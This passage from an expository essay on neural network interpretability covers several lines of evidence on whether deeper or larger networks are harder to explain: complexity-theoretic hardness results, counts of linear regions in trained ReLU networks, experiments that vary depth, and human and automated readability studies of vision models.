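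The explanation is shorter only because the layers repeat a step that the reader already understands. Ten layers that computed ten different functions would need ten descriptions. Depth kept the curves smooth in Liu and colleagues' Kolmogorov–Arnold network with four inputs, but stacked bilinear layers can produce polynomials that nobody can read in full.

The tent network is also delicate. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, most of the pieces disappeared. The number of pieces doubles only if every piece of one tent's output crosses ½, the middle of the next tent. If the peak reached only 0.45 instead of 1, the next tent would receive only inputs below ½, where it is a straight line, and repeating the tent would add no pieces. However, *On the Number of Linear Regions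 of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) points out that a small enough change to the weights never reduces the number of pieces. Networks with at least as many pieces therefore occupy a region of the possible weights, although the region may be tiny.

### Questions about a single decision

The tent map shows that a deep network can have a short explanation. Computer scientists have asked how much computation it takes to find such an explanation for networks in general. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) treat one kind of model as more interpretable than another if certain questions about its decisions take less computation to answer.

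Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant 5 points for a job, 3 for savings, 2 for owning a home and 1 for a guarantor, and accepts anyone with at least 6. An applicant with a job and savings has 8 points. Three questions about this decision are:

- *What is the smallest change that would reverse it?* Losing the job is enough, so the answer is one input.
- *What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees it?* The job and savings together are enough whatever the other inputs are, and no single input is, so the answer is two.
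- *If only some inputs are known, how many of the possible applicants would the model accept?* With a job, seven of the eight combinations of the other inputs lead to acceptance.

The first two are easy for any linear model of this kind, because the computer can rank the inputs by how much each supports the decision and work down the list. In a network with hidden layers, an input can support a decision in one context and count against it in another, so no such ranking exists.

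| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multi-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | easy | easy | hard |
| Smallest sufficient set | easy | hard | harder |
| Is a given set sufficient? | easy | easy | hard |
| Number of accepted cases | hard | easy | hard |

"Easy" means that some algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists under standard assumptions, such as P ≠ NP. The entry marked "harder" would probably remain hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly. For example, checking directly that 10 of 50 inputs are sufficient requires running the network on all 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) settings of the other 40. Finding the smallest sufficient set may require a similar check for many sets.

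These problems are hard because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. With inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) computes "not x", and ReLU(x₁ + … + xₙ − (n − 1)) computes "and", since it is 1 if all n inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any logical circuit can therefore be turned into a network, so questions about networks are at least as hard as the same questions about circuits.

The table doesn't rank models in a single order. One question is hard to answer even for decision trees, which many people consider the standard example of an interpretable model. Counting is hard for linear models, but a computer can approximate the count efficiently. Under standard assumptions, it can't do this for networks.

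### What extra layers add to the difficulty

All these results for networks already hold with a small, fixed number of layers, so Barceló and colleagues used a finer measure of difficulty, *parameterised complexity*, to compare shallow and deep networks. It assumes that one quantity is small, here the number k of inputs that may change, and classifies problems by whether the explosive growth in running time can depend on k alone. With 1,000 inputs and k = 5, an algorithm whose running time is 2ᵏ × n takes 32,000 steps, while one whose running time is nᵏ takes 10¹⁵.

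Problems that seem to have no algorithm of the better kind fall into levels. Barceló and colleagues use a version whose levels correspond to the depth of circuits built from majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. For networks whose weights have few digits, they prove that finding the smallest change

- is at least as hard as level t for networks with 3t + 3 layers, and
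- is no harder than level 3t + 7 for the same networks.

The problem for six layers (t = 1) lies within level 10, while the problem for 36 layers (t = 11) is at least as hard as level 11. If the levels differ, as most researchers in the field assume, the 36-layer networks are harder to explain in this sense.

This formalizes the common belief that deeper networks are less interpretable, but only coarsely. The general comparison is between networks with 3t + 3 layers and networks with 9t + 27, so it doesn't separate six layers from 12. The problem for six layers is already hard for level 1. The result also concerns only one question about inputs and outputs.

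Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied problems that include finding a *sufficient circuit* of limited size, which is a set of units that produces the network's output when all the others are switched off. This problem is NP-complete for one known input, and harder if the circuit has to work for every possible input. It stays hard when the network has few layers. They also proved that finding a small sufficient set of inputs is hard with just one hidden layer.

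Some weaker problems are easy, such as finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit is sufficient and contains at least one unit known to be essential to it, though others may be superfluous. We can find one by switching units off one at a time until the output changes. The circuit just before the change is quasi-minimal, because the last unit removed is essential to it. For a network of 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 runs, whatever its depth.

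Adolfi and colleagues suggest that when practical pruning methods succeed, it is because they solve problems like this one. This would also explain why the resulting circuits vary between methods and contain unnecessary parts. The difference between one input and all inputs may explain why circuits that pass a test on one set of examples can fail on others, as Drori's pronoun circuits did.

A network's behaviour may also have no single correct explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes a search for every circuit that could explain the behaviour of very small networks trained on logic gates. As the size setting rose from 2 to 5, the median number of valid circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The experiment varied overall size, so it doesn't show the effect of depth alone.

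### Worst cases and trained networks

A hardness theorem means that no efficient method works for every setting of the weights, but a typical trained network may still be easy to explain. The tent network is deep but easy to explain, and Gao and colleagues found a 12-node circuit for closing strings in a sparse transformer without solving the general problem. The theory also doesn't measure human effort. A computer can easily find the smallest change for a linear model with 10,000 inputs, but nobody could keep all the model's weights in mind.

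Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the mixed results of existing methods are evidence against this. Those results could also mean that the methods are poor, so I consider them weak evidence either way.

Counting straight pieces gives more direct evidence about trained networks. Hanin and Rolnick trained ordinary ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits, reaching 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and counted the pieces of each network's function along straight lines through the space of possible images. The count started close to the number of units, fell slightly early in training and then recovered. It stayed far below the exponential number that depth allows.

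In a network with three layers of 32 units, each layer can split every existing piece into at most 33, so a line could cross up to 33³ = 35,937 pieces. The expected number is only about 96, one for each unit. Hanin and Rolnick extended the theory to more dimensions in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019). On a plane, the same network should have about 96²/2 = 4,608 pieces, about as many as a single layer of 96 units. When Hanin and Rolnick trained the network to memorise random labels for random points, a task on which more pieces would help, the number of pieces rose by only a small factor.

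A unit adds a bend wherever its pre-activation crosses zero. For a unit to add many bends along one line, its pre-activation has to cross zero many times, which takes either very steep slopes or careful coordination between layers. The tent network has both. Networks with random starting weights rarely do, and gradient descent doesn't seem to find such weights easily. The theorem assumes moderate slopes, and training could in principle violate this assumption, so the evidence for trained networks comes from these fairly small experiments.

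Hanin and Rolnick suggest that depth may help more by making training easier than by adding expressive power. A later experiment in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) fits this view. On a synthetic task made up of subtasks, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers of 128 units learned successfully, compared with 16 of 40 networks with one hidden layer of 361 units and almost the same number of parameters.

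The piece counts don't establish that trained deep networks are readable. With 784 inputs, the theorem's limit for 96 units is on the order of 2⁹⁶ pieces whether the network is deep or shallow, far too many to list. How easily a network can be explained depends on whether its pieces follow a pattern. The tent network's 1,024 pieces follow one, but a network with 96 pieces of unrelated slopes might need 96 separate descriptions.

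### Experiments that vary depth

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate the effect of depth on interpretability. Such an experiment would compare networks that differ in depth but have the same number of parameters and similar accuracy, and would test how long a faithful explanation has to be or how well people understand it. Several experiments meet some of these conditions.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) comes closest to testing how depth affects interpretability. It describes networks that learned to draw pictures, with up to three layers more or fewer than a reference network and the other settings unchanged. Each network received a score for whether its learned weights kept their meaning when perturbed. The score peaked at a particular depth, which differed between pictures, and dropped quickly on both sides. If this holds more widely,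 a network can be too shallow to be readable as well as too deep. But adding layers without changing the other settings normally adds parameters too, and the score is only a proxy for what a person could explain.

A deeper network doesn't necessarily compute in more steps. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) trained transformers of several depths on the same synthetic data, for which it had a theoretical procedure with a known number of steps. Transformers below a minimum depth performed worse, while those above it seemed to spread the same computation over all their layers. The evidence for this is the pattern of similarity between layers, which doesn't identify what each layer does. If so, someone interpreting a deeper network would have more layers to examine but roughly the same procedure to describe.

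If a computation spreads over several layers, explaining them one at a time may miss part of it. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how much neighbouring layers depend on each other in seven public language models. Suppose a layer receives the number 2 and adds 1, and the next layer adds the square of whatever it receives. The second layer adds 9, but it would have added 4 without the first. The difference of 5 exists only because both layers are present. Kim and Lim divide this difference by the 9 that the second layer adds, which gives 0.56. For larger groups of layers, they first subtract everything that smaller groups can explain.

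In the 24-layer model Pythia-410M, training raised the score for pairs from 0.35 to 0.62 and the score for groups of six from 0.02 to 0.98. (The score can exceed 1, so it is not a share.) Removing the joint part harmed the output more than a random change of the same size did, for every model and group size tested. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, removing it multiplied the perplexity by 809, while the random change multiplied it by 2. The differences were much smaller in Amber-7B.

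Two of these models, Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, have the same width but 16 and 24 layers respectively. The deeper one has the lower score at every group size, for example 0.58 against 0.69 for pairs and 1.23 against 1.38 for groups of six. Stretching would produce this pattern, because six layers are a smaller fraction of the deeper model. But this is only one pair of models, and the deeper one also has more parameters. A high score doesn't rule out a short explanation, since the tent network has one even though its layers also depend on one another.

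Depth and width can also lead to different solutions to the same problem. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence*, trained transformers to continue sequences in which each number is the sum of the previous two, modulo 127, with some numbers hidden. A two-layer model of width 1,024 performed poorly when up to eight numbers in a row were missing. Either adding layers or widening the existing two fixed this.

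The models could skip over a gap by using an equivalent formula. If the eighth number is missing, for example, the ninth is twice the seventh plus the sixth. After eight missing numbers, the next is 55 times the last visible number plus 34 times the one before it. A wide layer can hold several such formulas side by side, one for each pattern of gaps. A deep model might instead fill in the gap step by step, which could be explained as applying the same rule repeatedly, as with the tent map. Chen and colleagues compared accuracy at different depths and widths, but not how easily people could explain the models, so this possible advantage of depth remains untested.

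Comparisons of existing models can't separate the effect of depth from that of other design differences. *Network Dissection* (2017) introduced a count of the distinct visual concepts that a network's units detect. In the follow-up, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the deep image classifier ResNet had the highest count and the much shallower AlexNet the lowest, which suggested that depth helps, although VGG, another classifier, had the highest count relative to its number of units. In the original experiments, tripling the number of units in one AlexNet layer also increased the count, so the count partly depends on width.

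In language models, the type of attention may matter more than size. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares circuits for three behaviours in six models. In models with *grouped-query attention*, where several attention heads share keys and values, the circuits were concentrated in one or two heads and stable across inputs. In similarly sized models without this sharing, the circuits were more diffuse and changed with the input. Comparing a shallow model with a deep one could therefore be misleading if the two also used different kinds of attention.

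## Human tests of larger vision models

Developers usually enlarge a model to make it more accurate, without requiring that it stay easy to interpret. A larger model could still be easier to interpret if having more units means that fewer features have to share a unit. Researchers have tested this on image classifiers, where people can often see at a glance what a set of pictures has in common.

### Nine models and 767 units

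Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel ran the first large test in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). They tested nine models, ranging from GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from the mid-2010s with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and a unit here is usually one filter's output. The other models included ResNet-50, a version of it with wider layers, and *vision transformers* (ViTs), which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Most of the nine had learned from ImageNet, a collection of about a million labelled photographs. Two had first learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, a method called CLIP.

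In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Two new images, one from each extreme, appeared between the two sets, and the participant had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Guessing would be right half the time. If all nine strong examples contain wheels and the weak ones don't, for example, the new image with a wheel is the obvious choice.

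The researchers randomly picked 84 units per model from layers throughout the network, and about 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all their quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. People did no better with larger models or with models trained on more data. They scored slightly lower with ConvNeXt and the ViT than with GoogLeNet. The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest effect of model size.

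The 80 percent accuracy also overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's activation range. When Zimmermann and colleagues retested two models with images from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th. Participants could recognise a unit's strongest examples without knowing much about its ordinary behaviour. Elhage and colleagues came to doubt their own readability test of SoLU models for a similar reason.

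### Right answers by elimination

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another problem with these trials. If the weak examples all show corn, a participant can reject the new image of corn without any idea what the unit detects.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 percent, but they scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent on a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. In the original study, participants had scored 83 percent on ResNet-50 and 80 percent on ViT-B/32. Subtracting the new baselines from those scores leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the ranking reverses.

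This depends on how the correction works. ResNet-50 gained 23 of the 40 points available above its baseline (57.5 percent), and ViT-B/32 gained nearly the same share, 26.4 of 46.4 (56.9 percent). The baseline isn't pure guesswork, because knowing what a unit doesn't respond to is part of understanding it. The control shows that small differences between models in the 2023 study mean little, but it doesn't suggest that the larger models were much easier to read.

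### Automated scores for 835 models

Testing every unit this way would be far too expensive. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that compares the new images with the examples, using a similarity measure trained on human judgements. Its scores for individual units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The program also picked out units that people later found especially easy or hard.

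Across 835 models and more than 70 million units, average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet the highest. Models that classified ImageNet more accurately tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units scored similarly in most models, and much of the difference between models came from nearly unreadable units. Layers that were wide relative to the rest of their network tended to score higher. This fits the idea that width reduces crowding, although other properties may vary with width too.

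These comparisons mix many differences in design, but in one experiment the researchers kept the design fixed and scored a ResNet-50 throughout its training. Its score jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then fell as its accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones. The range of functions the network could represent never changed, so the fall in readability must have come from what it learned.

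*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses another set of automated measures, which give a partly different ranking. Vision transformers usually score low, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. A bigger convolutional network can therefore look more or less readable depending on the measure. The program used for the 835 models performs the same task as the human participants, so it too can succeed by elimination.

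### Testing features instead of units

Comparing single units can also hide differences between models if superposition affects some more than others, as *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) found. The 2026 study therefore used sparse autoencoders to extract features and tested those.

The study covered six vision transformers. ViT-S and ViT-B are *supervised*, meaning they learned from labelled images. The other four are *foundation models*, which are trained for general use. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from images with text. All four are about the size of ViT-B. For each of 559 photographs, the researchers chose the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

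Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps showing where it is active in each, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. One group then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. To score a click, let p be the share of pixels with activation no higher than at the clicked point, and m the share with below-average activation. The score is

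- 0.5 × p/m for a click where activation is below average, and
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m) for any other click.

If 80 percent of the pixels are below average, a click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875 and one at the 40th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance, but random clicks would average 0.75 − m/2, where m is the fraction of pixels below average. In this example, that is 0.35. This puts features confined to a small area at a disadvantage. But the chosen features matter to the classification, so many probably lie on the main object, and people might do well just by clicking on it. Having people click without seeing the examples would show how much this helps.

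Other participants described the feature in words. *Plausibility* is how well a description matches the relevant parts of the nine photographs, according to a CLIP model, and unrelated descriptions average 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions are. The table gives the median scores, with the click score multiplied by 100, and participants' average confidence in their descriptions on a scale from 1 to 5:

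| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

ViT-B beat all four foundation models on the click score, plausibility and agreement. People felt most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest click score and agreement, so asking people how confident they are is a poor substitute for testing whether they are right.

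The size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers scored the same clicks against heatmaps from a different method, ViT-B got 73.8, DINOv3 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 and CLIP shrank from more than 6 points to less than 2, while DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed well behind.

The autoencoders may also affect the comparison, because they captured about 72 percent of the variation in ViT-B's representations but 90 percent in SigLIP's. If the part they miss is harder to understand, ViT-B will look more readable than it is. This can't explain all the differences in click scores, because the autoencoders captured almost the same share for ViT-S and ViT-B, whose scores differ by nearly 6 points.

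Extracting features also does not guarantee that each one is a single concept. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found that standard measures of such features in vision models did not agree with one another or with a score the team had checked in a user study. In an exploratory test, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in readability between autoencoder features and the original units.

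### Newer, more capable or larger

The 2026 study supports part of the earlier result, since the newer foundation models were not easier to understand than the supervised model of the same size. It provides only weak evidence about size, because it compares sizes in just one pair of models, the two supervised ones. The larger model, ViT-B, did better than ViT-S on clicks and agreement and about equally well on plausibility. ViT-B represents each patch with twice as many numbers, so this result is compatible with a benefit from width.

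Colin and colleagues also conclude that readability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but their six models are too few to rule out the trade-off that appeared among the 835 models. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The three readability measures had correlations of −0.48 to −0.60 with ImageNet accuracy, −0.54 to −0.77 with scores on a test of outlining objects, and close to zero with scores on a test of grouping parts of the same object.

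The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature's activation was within the image, which correlated at 0.91 with the click score. DINOv3's training encourages such local features, and its click score was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's. DINOv3 is also one of the most capable of the six models, so a capable model can have features that are easier to locate than DINOv2's.

### Counting labelled concepts

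The concept counts in *Network Dissection*, which put ResNet ahead of shallower networks, gave a more favourable picture of larger models. The method uses images in which people have outlined examples of 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures and objects. For each unit, it marks the places where activation is in the unit's top 0.5 percent and compares them with the outlined areas:

overlap = area in both / area in either

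A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the overlap is above 0.04. If the marked and outlined areas are the same size, they need to share only about 8 percent of their area. The researchers report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of the networks.

A larger network can detect more concepts even if its typical unit is harder to read. Suppose one network has 256 units, 100 of which detect different concepts, and another has 2,000 units, 200 of which do. The second network detects more concepts, but only 10 percent of its units are detectors, compared with 39 percent in the first. The 2023 study measured how readable a typical unit was, so both results can be correct.

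The results also depend on the list of concepts, because a unit gets no credit for detecting something that nobody outlined, even if people would recognise it immediately. A unit can pass even if it also responds to unrelated things. When the researchers showed people AlexNet units that earlier raters had found interpretable, people accepted the automatic label for 71 percent of those in the last convolutional layer but only 37 percent in the first. The comparison between networks used only the last convolutional layer and included no transformers.

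Units can also become harder to interpret without any loss of information, as in the earlier example of two rotated features. When the researchers randomly rotated the representation in one AlexNet layer, its units detected 80 percent fewer concepts. The network would still give exactly the same answers if the next layer reversed the rotation.

### What the tests leave out

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size. CLIP models, for example, differ from supervised ones in both their data and their training objective, and ConvNeXt differs from GoogLeNet in almost every part of its design. The models in the 2023 study were also small. A vision transformer with 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, already existed, but the researchers couldn't test it because its weights were not public.

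Predicting where or when a unit is active is only part of explaining a network. Someone who identifies a wheel detector still doesn't know whether the model would classify a car correctly without it.

The scores also don't account for the number of units. GoogLeNet has roughly 7,000, while the 835 models average about 84,000 each. Even if all these units were equally readable, labelling every unit in the average model would take about 12 times as many labels as GoogLeNet needs, and the labels still wouldn't explain how the units work together. Explaining a single decision might take far fewer labels, but these experiments didn't measure how many units a decision depends on.
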